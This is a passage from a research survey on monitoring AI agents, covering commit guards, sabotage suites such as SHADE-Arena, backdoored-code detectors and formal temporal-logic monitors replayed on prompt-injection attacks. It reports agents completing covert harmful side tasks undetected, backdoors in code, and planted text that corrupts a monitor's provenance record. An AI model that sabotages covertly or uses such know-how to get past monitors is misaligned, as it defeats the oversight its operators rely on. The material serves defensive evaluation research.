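A monitor can also approve an action correctly and still let harm through, because the facts can change before the tool runs. Suppose an enforcer approves the shop's payment to account 2207, but the owner withdraws approval for the supplier before the payment is made. The enforcer could block the payment whenever the supplier's record has changed since the agent read it, but then it would also block the payment if someone had only corrected the supplier's phone number.

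*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures how often "commit guards", which make a final check at the moment an action takes effect, block actions needlessly. The tests cover 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access. For each operation, they pair changes that make the pending action unsafe with similar changes that don't.

In one example, an agent tries to release a data snapshot for use. When the agent read the record, the snapshot had passed validation and the record was at version 17. Zheng and colleagues compare three guards. An "epoch guard" blocks the release if anything in the system has changed since that read, a "version guard" blocks it if this record has changed, and a "predicate guard" rechecks whether the conditions for a safe release hold.

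| Change before the release | Epoch guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, version becomes 18 | Block | Block | Block |
| Audit entry changes, version becomes 18 | Block | Block | Allow |
| Someone writes a note elsewhere, version stays 17 | Block | Allow | Allow |

Zheng and colleagues ran the operations on a real database, with another program making a change just before each action took effect. Each of the three guards made 3,520 decisions, and none let an unsafe action through. In the 1,600 cases where the change was harmless, the epoch guard blocked every action, the version guard blocked 80%, and the predicate guard blocked none.

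The 80% reflects only the mix of changes in the test, because the version guard blocks after every harmless change to the record and after no harmless change elsewhere. It doesn't estimate how often the guard would block needlessly in practice. In a separate test with 16 programs making changes at random times, the version guard's needless blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%.

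The predicate guard's perfect result also depends on the test, which defines a safe action by the same conditions the guard checks. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that those conditions didn't cover, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use. The predicate guard missed all five. The epoch and version guards each caught three, because those hazards changed the record. Blocking after any change to a record is wasteful, but it gives some protection against hazards that the conditions leave out.

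For an enforcer, it matters whether the check and the action happen as one operation. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change between a separate check and the action, 45.5% of actions were unsafe, the same as with no check. Ferrando's requirement that checks and effects happen one at a time covers this case. When the timing was random, a separate check let through at most 0.2% unsafe actions, but the whole operation typically took less than a millisecond, which left little time for a change.

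The gap would be much longer with a learned monitor. SafetyDrift's judge took 588 milliseconds per step, and the facts could change in that time. A learned monitor could still assess whether the action serves the user's request, but a fast check of the current facts should follow as part of the action.

The guard also shouldn't rely on the agent for the facts it checks. When the version guard used the version number in the agent's request, 4.9% of actions in the main replay were unsafe. Agents sometimes gave a different number from the one they had read, and that number could match the new version by chance. When the system kept its own record of the version the agent had read, no actions were unsafe.

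The notice an agent receives after a block affects what it does next. Zheng and colleagues tested this with four small open models, in cases where retrying the blocked action was always unsafe. When the notice contained only a statement that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record, the agents retried 48.2% of the time. With the current record included, the rate fell to 26.6%. With both the current record and the condition that had failed, it fell to 1.6%.

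## Suites for detecting sabotage

In the shop's attacked run, the harm begins with text that an attacker planted in an email. A monitor can look for that text or check whether the account number came from it. Sabotage tests remove both clues, because the request and the emails are benign and the suspected source of harm is the agent itself. Suppose the agent pays the right account but also sends the shop's customer list to an outside address. No message told it to, so the monitor has to judge whether the extra email serves the owner's task.

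Research on this problem is called AI control. Usually, a weaker model that the developer trusts reads the work of a stronger model that the developer doesn't, and refers suspicious cases to a person. The stronger model's explanations are poor evidence because a saboteur has a reason to mislead.

### How SHADE-Arena scores a run

Kutasov, Sun and colleagues built SHADE-Arena in 2025, and several later tests reuse its tasks or its style of monitor. It has 17 pairs of tasks, each with an ordinary main task and a harmful side task. The agent's instructions include both tasks, but the monitor's include only the main one. The monitor reads the transcript and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The agent succeeds only if it completes both tasks and the suspicion score stays below a threshold.

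Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best monitor in the original tests, with an AUROC of 0.87. That result is now mainly of historical interest because both the monitors and the agents have changed.

Later reports mostly give the agent's success rate, which is hard to convert into a detection rate. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded undetected 18% of the time when it could reason at length before acting. The monitor would have missed 30% of the completed sabotage if the agent completed both tasks in 60% of its runs, but 90% if it completed both in only 20%. The monitor used an internal Anthropic threshold, and VentureBeat doesn't give the false-positive rate at that threshold.

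The rates aren't comparable over time either. *SHADE-Arena*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, gives Claude Mythos Preview a success rate of about 4% to 5%, the highest in that comparison. Opus 4.6 had already reached 18%, so the two figures must come from different setups, most likely because Anthropic had improved the monitor. Anthropic considers the newer Mythos 5.1 one of the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

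### Results at a stated false-positive rate

*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, combines six main tasks, most of them software work, with nine side tasks. The side tasks range from copying a line into a file to solving a puzzle that would take a person about two hours. METR set each monitor's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 5%, measured on runs in which the agent did only the main task.

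The monitors caught an average of 52% of GPT-5's completed side tasks when they saw only its actions and output, and 80% when they could also read its reasoning. (The introduction reports a gain of over 50 percentage points, but the results show 28.) Access to reasoning made less difference with Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning. More capable monitors generally caught more side tasks, while more capable agents generally completed more of them undetected.

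These results cover 2025 models on a small set of tasks, and METR describes the work as early. They also measure how well a monitor detects any work unrelated to the main task, not just sabotage, because several side tasks are harmless, such as counting the fruits in a list. The runs used to set the threshold contain no instructed extra work, so a monitor that flagged every unrelated action could do very well on this test and still raise too many false alarms in deployment, where agents may have good reasons for small unrequested steps.

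*Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) uses a 5% false-positive rate and 164 tasks from SHADE-Arena and a related suite for agents that operate a computer. The paper uses 5% because that rate allows about eight false alarms on 164 harmless runs, while a 1% rate allows about two, which is too few for a stable estimate. A stricter threshold would need more harmless runs. The paper doesn't claim that 5% would be acceptable in deployment.

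### Failed attempts and accidental harm

In a test with hidden side tasks, the agent may complete the side task, try and fail, or never try. If the tester labels runs only by outcome, failed attempts get the same label as runs with no attempt.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) labels 106 SHADE-Arena transcripts by outcome. The 71 transcripts in which the side task succeeded count as deceptive, and the other 35 are controls. Under this rule, a transcript in which the agent tried to do harm and failed is a control, so correctly flagging it would count as a false positive. The study also excludes a pair of tasks about election tampering because an agent could too easily complete the harmful one through incompetence, in which case an outcome label would mark an honest mistake as sabotage.

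The best label depends on what the monitor is for. A company that wants to limit damage may care mostly about completed side tasks, but one that wants to know whether its agent can be trusted would also want an alarm for failed attempts. A suite can support both uses if it records attempts and outcomes separately.

### The same score from different monitors

Two monitors can give very different suspicion scores to the same run. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) measured this with 16 models and 2,904 recorded coding sessions. Apollo inserted failures such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions into real sessions, and each model rated the severity of the failure from 1 to 10. The reference ratings came from a longer process involving several models that knew what Apollo had inserted.

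Two of Apollo's examples show why each monitor needs its own threshold. In one, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production process, which made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. In the other, an agent saved a website token that is public by design.

| Rating by | Unrequested production run | Public token saved in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Reference process | 8 | 2 |
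| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |

With an alarm threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 raises an alarm in both cases, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raise none. A threshold of 5 would separate the cases correctly for the latter two models, but no threshold separates them for GPT-5.5.

Across all sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked severity best, with a correlation of 0.90 between its ranking and the reference. Averaging the ratings of different models worked better than asking one model repeatedly, because repetition doesn't remove a model's consistent bias. The test doesn't show how well the models detect sabotage. The failures are ordinary, Apollo told each model which kind of failure to look for, and the post reports correlations and average errors but no detection or false-positive rates. Models also produced the reference, so a high score partly means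 agreement with other models, but Apollo checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with the reference in 99.

### False alarms on research work

Agents that do AI research can look suspicious while following the rules. In *RSI Control* (Zhou and Sehwag, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 71 of 395 harmless research runs a suspicion score above 50 out of 100. Of these, 62 scored that high because the agent had used a public benchmark to guide its work, which the task allowed as long as the agent did not train on the benchmark itself.

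GPT-5.6 Sol needed a threshold of 98 to bring its false-positive rate down to 2%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which gave nearly all the harmless runs a score of 5 or less, needed a threshold of 4. A threshold of 50 for both would flag 18% of the harmless runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and none with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Harmless runs from office tasks would not have revealed this problem, so a monitor for research agents needs a threshold set on research runs.

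### Detecting backdoors by counting words

Debsarkar and Nahata (2026), in *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors*, asked whether a detector could do well on sabotage data without finding any sabotage. Their main dataset contains single programs, not agent runs. Each solves a competitive-programming problem, and some contain a backdoor, a deliberate flaw that lets the program pass the public tests but makes it give a wrong answer on an input the attacker chose.

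One simple classifier was trained on the frequencies of words and word pairs in the code, with comments removed. A second was trained only on the problem's difficulty, its number of test cases and the length of its description, without the code. On the standard test set, the word classifier had an AUROC of 0.806 and the problem classifier 0.766. Each scored higher than 20 of the 24 open-weight language models that earlier work had prompted to act as monitors. The median AUROC of those 24 models was 0.610.

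The comparison is somewhat generous to the classifiers, which learned from labelled examples of the same dataset while the language models had only a prompt. But neither classifier runs the program or follows its logic, so the labels must be partly predictable from something other than the backdoor. Debsarkar and Nahata found two reasons:

- People wrote the honest programs and language models wrote the backdoored ones, so their coding styles differ.
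- The test set includes a backdoored program only if its backdoor works. If it fails, the honest solution to the same problem goes in instead. Backdoors work more often on problems with few test cases, so the backdoored programs come from problems with about 21 test cases on average, compared with 39 for the honest ones.

To examine the effect of authorship, Debsarkar and Nahata had Claude Sonnet 5 write new honest and backdoored programs. They then retrained the word classifier on every combination of authors for 99 problems.

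| | Backdoors by older models | Backdoors by Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest programs by people | 0.789 | 0.953 |
| Honest programs by Sonnet 5 | 0.905 | 0.749 |

The classifier had its highest AUROC, 0.953, when people wrote the honest programs and Sonnet 5 wrote the backdoors. A benchmark that adds backdoors from a newer model but keeps its old human-written solutions could therefore become easier for a detector that only recognises style.

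Using one author for both kinds of program doesn't solve the problem. The AUROC is still 0.749, partly because the prompts for the two kinds differ. Sonnet 5 used a particular program layout 67% of the time when asked for a backdoor and 38.5% of the time when asked for an honest solution. Using almost the same prompt for both reduced the AUROC to 0.693.

### Simple features at strict thresholds

The word classifier is much weaker when it is allowed only a few false alarms. Debsarkar and Nahata compared it with Claude Sonnet 5 as a monitor on about 55 problems whose backdoors they had confirmed were real. They report the classifier's results only at a 2% false-positive rate.

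| Detector and programs | Caught at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 monitor, original programs | 76% | 78% | 81% |
| Word classifier, original programs | – | 36% | – |
| Sonnet 5 monitor, all programs by Sonnet 5 | 72% | 74% | 80% |
| Word classifier, all programs by Sonnet 5 | – | 4% | – |

The word classifier caught only 4% of the backdoors in the programs that Sonnet 5 wrote, compared with 2% for random flagging. The Sonnet 5 monitor caught most backdoors in both sets, so the style differences can't explain its whole score. Replacing the human-written honest programs with Sonnet 5's changed the monitor's AUROC only from 0.944 to 0.966.

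These results show that a high AUROC on this dataset isn't enough to establish that a monitor can find sabotage. They don't prove that the 24 earlier monitors relied on style or problem difficulty, and Debsarkar and Nahata don't claim that they do. Developers of new monitors should at least report how much better their monitors perform than a word count at the same false-positive rate.

The detection rate also depends on which harmless programs set the threshold. At a 2% false-positive rate, the Sonnet 5 monitor caught 61% of Sonnet 5's confirmed backdoors when human-written programs set the threshold and 74% of the same backdoors when Sonnet 5's own honest programs did. These rates are imprecise because the 2% threshold depends on the two highest-scoring programs out of 99.

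### Backdoors that don't work

Some of the programs labeled as backdoored in the dataset aren't really sabotaged. Of the 172 in the standard test set, 17 give a wrong answer only on an input that the problem's rules forbid, and another seven fail a public test. A monitor that passes one of the 17 as harmless loses credit even though its verdict is reasonable.

Bad labels can also distort comparisons between agents. Before checking the labels, Debsarkar and Nahata found that the Sonnet 5 monitor caught 77% of the older models' backdoors and only 37% of Sonnet 5's, at a 2% false-positive rate. But 40 of Sonnet 5's 99 backdoors failed the check, compared with 14 of the older models'. On the 54 problems where both backdoors were real, the monitor caught 78% of the older models' backdoors and 61% of Sonnet 5's, and the 95% interval for the difference only just excludes zero. The gap may have narrowed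 partly because this comparison used fewer problems.

Agent runs can also contain simple clues to whether they are harmful. Debsarkar and Nahata examined five sets of runs from ControlArena, a collection of sabotage tests from the UK AI Security Institute. The same three models produced both the harmful and the harmless runs, but character count alone helped to separate them in four of the five sets, with an AUROC of up to 0.802. A likely reason is that an agent with two tasks does a different amount of work from an agent with one. Testers could reduce this clue by giving the agent a permitted second task in the harmless runs, such as one of METR's harmless side tasks.

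### Instructed and spontaneous sabotage

In SHADE-Arena and METR's test, the agent does the side task because its instructions tell it to, so the results measure its ability to sabotage rather than its propensity to do so. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists SHADE-Arena under sabotage capability and uses other tests for propensity. A monitor's detection rate on instructed sabotage may not carry over to spontaneous sabotage.

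An agent instructed to do harm can refuse, which wouldn't happen if it had chosen to do harm by itself. In METR's runs, o3-pro almost always refused plainly harmful side tasks, such as installing a package with a known severe vulnerability. METR's catch rates for GPT-5 include only completed side tasks, so refusals don't count as misses. But if agents refuse the worst tasks more often, the completed runs will overrepresent mild ones.

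METR also found that many agents openly discussed the side task they were instructed to do, and that only a small minority of runs involved an interesting attempt to hide it. An agent acting on its own has no instruction to repeat, so the benefit of reading its reasoning could be smaller than the 28 points METR measured with GPT-5. It could also be larger if the agent isn't trying to hide anything and explains what it is doing. The instructed runs can't show which is more likely.

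The frequency of sabotage in these suites is also artificial, because the tester decides how many runs contain a side task. Nobody knows how often agents commit sabotage unprompted in deployment, so a monitor's precision there is unknown.

The cheating runs that Shiromani and Richter used have the same limitation, because those agents also had instructions to cheat. OpenAI's re-runs of environments where its model had misbehaved are closer to spontaneous misbehaviour, but a tester may need many re-runs to collect enough examples to estimate a detection rate.

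## Formal monitors replayed on recorded attacks

Nearly all the monitors in the tests so far are language models, trained classifiers or lists of patterns. Kekatos and colleagues instead used the log-checking tool MonPoly to test formal rules on published runs from AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge. The rules flagged 70% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 72% of those in STAC. But the temporal logic contributed almost nothing to these figures, because the recordings lack the events the rules refer to. A smaller experiment, on where a payee's account number came from, gives a better idea of what a formal monitor can add.

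### Reading a rule in temporal logic

The rules are in MonPoly's language, metric first-order temporal logic. The name reflects what a rule can refer to: earlier events ("temporal"), data such as account numbers ("first-order") and time limits ("metric"). One rule is that a destructive action needs an earlier approval:

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | At every point in the run |
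| ∀a | For every action a |
| destructive(a) | Action a deletes or cancels something |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true too |
| ◆ | Now or at some earlier point |
| approved(a) | Action a receives approval |

MonPoly searches for breaches, so it takes the rule in the opposite form:

destructive(a) ∧ ¬◆ approved(a)

This matches any action that is destructive and (∧) has not (¬) had approval at any point so far. The other four rules have the same form and cover switching off a protection, committing money, sending data to others, and changing a setting or operating a device.

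### How a tool name becomes a verdict

The tool names in a recording have to be translated into events such as "destructive". Kekatos and colleagues did this with a script that looks for certain words in each name. A name containing "delete", "cancel" or "wipe" produces a destructive event, and one containing "confirm", "approve" or "verify" produces an approval. Tools that only read data produce no event.

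One of the STAC attacks, chain 395, has four calls:

| Tool call | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| search_db | None | – |
| read | None | – |
| confirm_for_deletion | Approval in chain 395 | – |
| delete | Destructive action in chain 395 | No alarm, because an approval came first |

Kekatos and colleagues use this chain to illustrate the rule, but it also shows how the rule can fail. Every STAC chain is an attack, so the rule should have raised an alarm and didn't. The "approval" was a tool call by the agent, and the tool's name doesn't establish that any person agreed to the deletion.

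The translation also makes the rule weaker than the formula. It keeps each event's class and chain number but drops the arguments, so any approval in a chain covers every later action in it. For example, approval to delete one file would also cover a later payment.

### Detection and false alarms

The AgentDojo results below are for a GPT-4o agent with no defence. A run counts as flagged if any of the five rules fires at any step.

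| Recordings | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%), at the final step | No harmless runs |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The 95% interval for the false-positive rate is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%, because it is based on only 123 harmless AgentDojo runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules could help select runs for human review but are too imprecise for blocking. Across the 22 models whose undefended runs AgentDojo publishes, the detection rate ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and the false-positive rate from 16.7% to 34.8%.

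On R-Judge, an alarm is hardly informative, with a likelihood ratio of 1.4. Kekatos and colleagues explain that most of its unsafe records are harmful because of what a text contains, such as private data or bad advice, which no rule about the order of tool calls can detect. The word lists may also fail to match many of the tool names in these records, since most of them come from a benchmark of planted instructions for agents with tools.

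The AgentDojo average hides large differences between the four suites.

| Suite | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 19 of 24 (79.2%) | 1.2 |
| Slack | 63.9% | 4 of 26 (15.4%) | 4.2 |
| Travel | 16.5% | 3 of 27 (11.1%) | 1.5 |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 10 of 46 (21.7%) | 2.9 |

The banking suite has the highest detection rate but the least informative alarms. It produces more than half of all false alarms because its ordinary tasks also involve moving money. For example, a rule that flags every unapproved payment will flag the payment in one task by Debenedetti and colleagues, where the user asks the agent to send Spotify the difference after a price rise.

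About 27 of the 124 "harmless" runs are probably attacker goals presented as user requests, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Kekatos and colleagues describe each harmless run as a user task with no attack, and their 124 runs include one they excluded because it had no tool calls. But Debenedetti and colleagues list only 97 user tasks. Adding the 27 attacker goals gives 124, and the counts match in every suite. AgentDojo also runs the attacker goals alone as ordinary requests to check that an agent can achieve them, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

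If so, the counts for the four suites imply a false-positive rate of about 15% to 34% on real user tasks, depending on how many of the flagged runs were attacker goals. The true rate is probably below 29.3%, because attacker goals usually involve the kinds of action that the rules flag. The paper doesn't mention this.

### Why the logic makes no difference here

None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo contains an approval event. The condition "¬◆ approved(a)" is therefore always true, and the rule

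destructive(a) ∧ ¬◆ approved(a)

gives the same verdicts as

destructive(a)

The five formulas amount to a list of risky kinds of action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a set of keyword rules would produce the same verdicts.

A better translation couldn't fix this, because each AgentDojo run has only one user message, sent at the start, before the agent has proposed any action for the user to approve.

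STAC is nearly the same, with approval events in only six of its 483 chains. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the 136 misses on STAC to final actions outside the five classes, such as calendar changes and edits to spam rules, but at least one miss, on chain 395, had a different cause.

The STAC result was checked by running the same rules through VeriMon, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and DejaVu, an independent monitor that uses a different method. Both flagged the same 347 chains as MonPoly. Since all three monitors read the same translated events, their agreement confirms that MonPoly evaluated the formula correctly, but not that the events describe the runs correctly.

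The 70.1% is therefore weak evidence for or against formal monitoring. If a language-model judge did better on these runs, that would show only that it outperformed a keyword list.

### Alarms before the harmful call

Kekatos and colleagues also measured timing, by comparing the first alarm with the last harmful call.

| First alarm | AgentDojo, successful attacks | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last harmful call | 1,012 (52.4%) | 57 (11.8%) |
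| At that call | 342 (17.7%) | 297 (61.5%) |
| Never | 577 (29.9%) | 129 (26.7%) |

In AgentDojo, early alarms typically came one call ahead, with a mean of 2.19 and a maximum of 13. In STAC, most alarms come only at the last step because the chains look harmless until then. An enforcer that holds that last call could still prevent the harm.

Kekatos and colleagues describe the early alarms as preventive, but the 52.4% figure is hard to interpret. The rules fire on any payment, so if the agent pays a bill for the user and then pays the attacker, the alarm on the bill counts as an early warning of the attack. That alarm would be classed as premature in StepShield. The study doesn't separate early alarms on the attacker's actions from those on the user's own task, which are probably common in banking, where the rules flag 79.2% of harmless runs.

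The detection rate has the same problem, because a successful attack counts as detected even if the monitor flagged only something the user had requested.

### Two bank transfers

To reduce the false alarms, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the missing approvals with information that AgentDojo does record. Their example is two banking runs with the same three calls, much like the two versions of the shop's run.

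| Call | Honest run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Contains a supplier's invoice | Contains a planted instruction to pay someone else |
| Look up past transactions | Returns the supplier's account | Returns the supplier's account |
| Send money | To the supplier's account | To the attacker's account |

The original rule on payments flags both runs, because both send money without an approval. The new rule flags a transfer only if the account has not already appeared in the account records:

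transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆ known_payee(p)

Here the history of the run does change the verdict. In both runs, the lookup makes the supplier a known payee. The honest transfer goes to the supplier's account, so the rule doesn't fire. In the attacked run, the attacker's account appears only in the text of the email, so "known_payee" is never true of it and the rule fires at the third call.

A similar rule for the workspace suite flags an email only if the recipient is missing from earlier directory data, such as calendar participants. The table compares each new rule with the single rule it replaces.

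| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, any transfer | 79.2% | 11 of 25 (44.0%) | 1.8 |
| Banking, unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 (24.0%) | 2.9 |
| Workspace, any sending or sharing | 42.5% | 7 of 46 (15.2%) | 2.8 |
| Workspace, unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 (10.9%) | 3.6 |

In banking, the provenance check removed 5 of the 11 false alarms and 53 of the 456 correct ones. Dropping alarms at random at the rate seen in the attacks would have removed about one false alarm. The check therefore seems to distinguish honest payments from attacks, although the intervals for the two false-positive rates are wide (27% to 63% before, 12% to 43% after). The harmless set also seems to include attacker goals, and some or all of the six remaining false alarms may be on those. The workspace result depends on two runs.

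Kekatos and colleagues also pooled 700 harmless banking runs, which repeat the same 25 tasks with 28 agent configurations. The check removed the alarm in 75 runs and added none, for which they report a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻²³. This p-value means little, because the new rule can fire only where the old one does, so it could never have added an alarm, and because runs that repeat the same tasks are not independent. The drop in the false-alarm rate, about 11 percentage points, is more informative. It is smaller than the 20 points for GPT-4o, but false alarms fell in 20 of the 22 undefended models and stayed the same in the other two.

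The gain is also smaller when the new rules are used with the rest of the set, because a harmless run that no longer triggers the payment rule may still trigger another. Across all four suites, the two provenance rules together lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 29.0% to 24.2%, with detection almost unchanged at about 69%. If 1% of runs were attacks, precision would rise only from 2.4% to 2.8%.

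A rule engine with custom code could make the same check, so Kekatos and colleagues claim only that the check can be written in one line of temporal logic that an existing tool can run.

### Corrupting the provenance record

The provenance rules work only if an attacker can't add accounts to the list of known payees. But the monitor builds that list from the text of the run, some of which the attacker wrote.

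Kekatos and colleagues tested this by planting text in the recorded runs that the two rules had flagged. In the most damaging versions, the text made the monitor treat the attacker's account or address as known. The banking rule then lost 94.0% of its 403 correct alarms, and the workspace rule lost 99.0% of its 203. The experiment did not run an agent, so it shows only that the text can mislead the monitor.

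In the stricter version of the provenance rule, an account counts as known only if a lookup that the agent had issued returned it.

| Banking rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Correct alarms lost to planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original provenance check | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94.0% |
| Check tied to a real lookup | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |

The 0% result follows almost directly from the design, because the stricter rule ignores any text that doesn't answer a lookup, and the planted text answered none. The result confirms that the change closes this weakness but is little evidence about other attacks. Kekatos and colleagues note that the check would fail if an attacker could forge a matching lookup or take control of the tool that answers it.

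The two versions gave the same results on the unmodified recordings in both suites. A benchmark that only replays existing runs would therefore rate them equally good, even though one loses nearly all its correct alarms when an attacker targets the monitor itself.

Kekatos and colleagues propose three further conditions that they could not test:

- a trusted contact must date from before the current session;
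- an approval must apply to the exact payee and amount;
- a payment to a new payee needs explicit confirmation.

The last of these would suit the shop, which sometimes has to pay a supplier for the first time. The agent could make the payment once the owner had confirmed the new account.

### Approvals, timestamps and other missing fields

The untested conditions need information that the recordings don't contain. Kekatos and colleagues counted how many runs or records include each kind.

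| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| User confirmation | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Identity of the recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Identity of the object acted on | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | None | None | None |
| Structured record of the system's state | None | None | None |
| Whether an action can be undone | None | None | None |

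The 4.6% for user confirmation in AgentDojo can't refer to replies to a proposed action, since each run has only one user message.

STAC has several user messages per run, so the researchers searched them for language that grants permission. A loose search found it in 70 chains and a strict one in 39, many more than the six with an approval event. But the permission came before the harmful step, where it could have affected the verdict, in only three chains.

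As a control, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, which tests agents on airline and retail tasks with a simulated customer. The benchmark's written policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per run, on average | 1.0 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| Runs with approval before the change or harmful step | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

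Approvals appear when the test gives the user a chance to answer, so they are not inherently hard to record. They appeared at a rate of 46% to 65% in both domains and with both agents (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

A formal monitor may also be useful for checking approvals in τ-bench. About 89% of the runs change something, and roughly four in ten of those have no recognised approval beforehand, even though the policy requires one. Either the agents often broke the policy or the search missed many approvals. The study doesn't determine which, and it reports no detection rate for τ-bench because the runs have no attack labels. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

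They also propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event. The values below show how the shop's honest payment might look.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | 2 April, 10:14 |
| Actor | The shop's agent |
| Tool | Bank payment tool |
| Action | Payment |
| Object | March invoice |
| Recipient | Account ending 2207 |
| Source | Past-payments lookup at step 3 |
| Approval ID | The owner's approval of this payment |
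| Session ID | This run |
| State before | Invoice unpaid |
| State after | Invoice paid |
| Trust domain | Bank records |

Current benchmarks record the tool and action, and sometimes the object and recipient. They don't record the timestamp, approval, session, states or trust domain. According to Kekatos and colleagues, adding these would take little work, because the test software has the information when the agent calls the tool.

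A field for approvals is useful only if someone can give approval. AgentDyn's agents are instructed not to ask for confirmation, so the field would stay empty.

The recordings have no timestamps, so they also can't test rules with time limits. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test these rules. One rule allows an agent to export data only if consent is less than 24 hours old. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. It also gave the right verdict on all 1,400 traces they generated to match their own rules. These tests confirm that MonPoly applies time limits correctly, but they don't show how often such rules would catch a real attack.

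### Errors in the keyword matching

All the results depend on the script that classifies tools by name, and its first version had two serious errors. The list of approval words included "ack" (for "acknowledge"), which also appears in "Slack", so each of the 595 calls to invite or remove a Slack user counted as an approval and silenced every later alarm in the run. The word "transaction" caused the opposite error, because the script treated looking up past transactions as a payment.

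Kekatos and colleagues corrected both errors after seeing results, and they also report the figures from before the corrections. Detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and false positives fell from 31.7% to 29.3%. MonPoly would have evaluated both versions of the formulas correctly, so its reliability could not prevent these mistakes.

To measure the remaining errors, they labelled 54 tools by hand without looking at the detection results. The script had put 47 of them in the right class. Using the hand labels raised detection on AgentDojo to 79.9%, but it also raised false positives to 43.9%, lowering the likelihood ratio from 2.4 to 1.8. The more accurate labels made alarms less informative because the script had missed risky actions in many harmless runs. This further suggests that the kind of action is a poor guide to whether a run is an attack.

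### Replay without a live agent

The study doesn't show how an agent would respond if these rules blocked its actions. MonPoly's speed and memory use are unlikely to be obstacles, since it processed at least 52,000 events per second and used no more than 14 MB of memory in these tests.

Formal monitors have also run alongside live agents. Maris, an earlier system cited by Kekatos and colleagues, calls MonPoly while agents are working, but it was tested on only three applications with 20 synthetic queries each. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a newer system that checks each proposed tool call against temporal-logic rules before the call runs. If it blocks a call, it tells the agent which call must come first or how to correct the arguments. The system uses a language model to label the user's task and the tool results that are in ordinary language, so its verdicts depend partly on that model.

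## Formal and learned monitors on the same cases

Kekatos and colleagues ran formal rules on recorded attacks but didn't run a learned monitor on the same recordings, so their results can't show whether formal or learned monitors work better. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. Its solver-based monitor caught far more violations than a language-model judge on runs selected for enforceable rules, but the two were nearly tied on AgentDojo. Neither this study nor the others below compares the two kinds of monitor on fully equal terms.

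### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison between a formal and a learned monitor should meet seven conditions:

1. Both monitors judge the same runs. In a live test, each monitor changes what the agent does next, so the runs differ even when the tasks are the same.
2. Both see the same fields. If only the formal monitor received the shop's past-payments lookup, the test would mostly measure how useful the lookup is.
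3. Both work from the same written policy.
4. Both have the same false-positive rate, or the results allow a comparison at the same rate.
5. Both get similar tuning, and nobody adjusts either one on the test runs.
6. The labels don't come from either monitor or its rules.
7. The report gives the cost of both, including the time people spend writing rules.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proposes a similar reporting standard. It adds that reports should state whether the agent can see that a monitor has blocked it and include repeated live runs with and without the monitor.

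The table applies the seven conditions to Ray's tests, VIGIL and three other studies. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) scores customer-service conversations in several ways. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) and *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) each present a formal enforcer and compare it with other guardrails. The second paper's enforcer is called Agent-C.

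| Study | Monitors compared | Conditions met | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | A solver, two rule-based guardrails and a judge | Same runs and written policy; the judge sees the whole trace | Unequal false-positive rates; only violations visible in the trace; no cost for the judge |
| Im | A simple rule-based check and several judges | Same runs; human labels; cost | Only the check gets a fact from the answer key; unequal false-positive rates |
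| Soteria | A formal monitor with a planner, a judge and two other monitors | Same tasks, written policy and models; cost | Different runs; its own rules define a violation |
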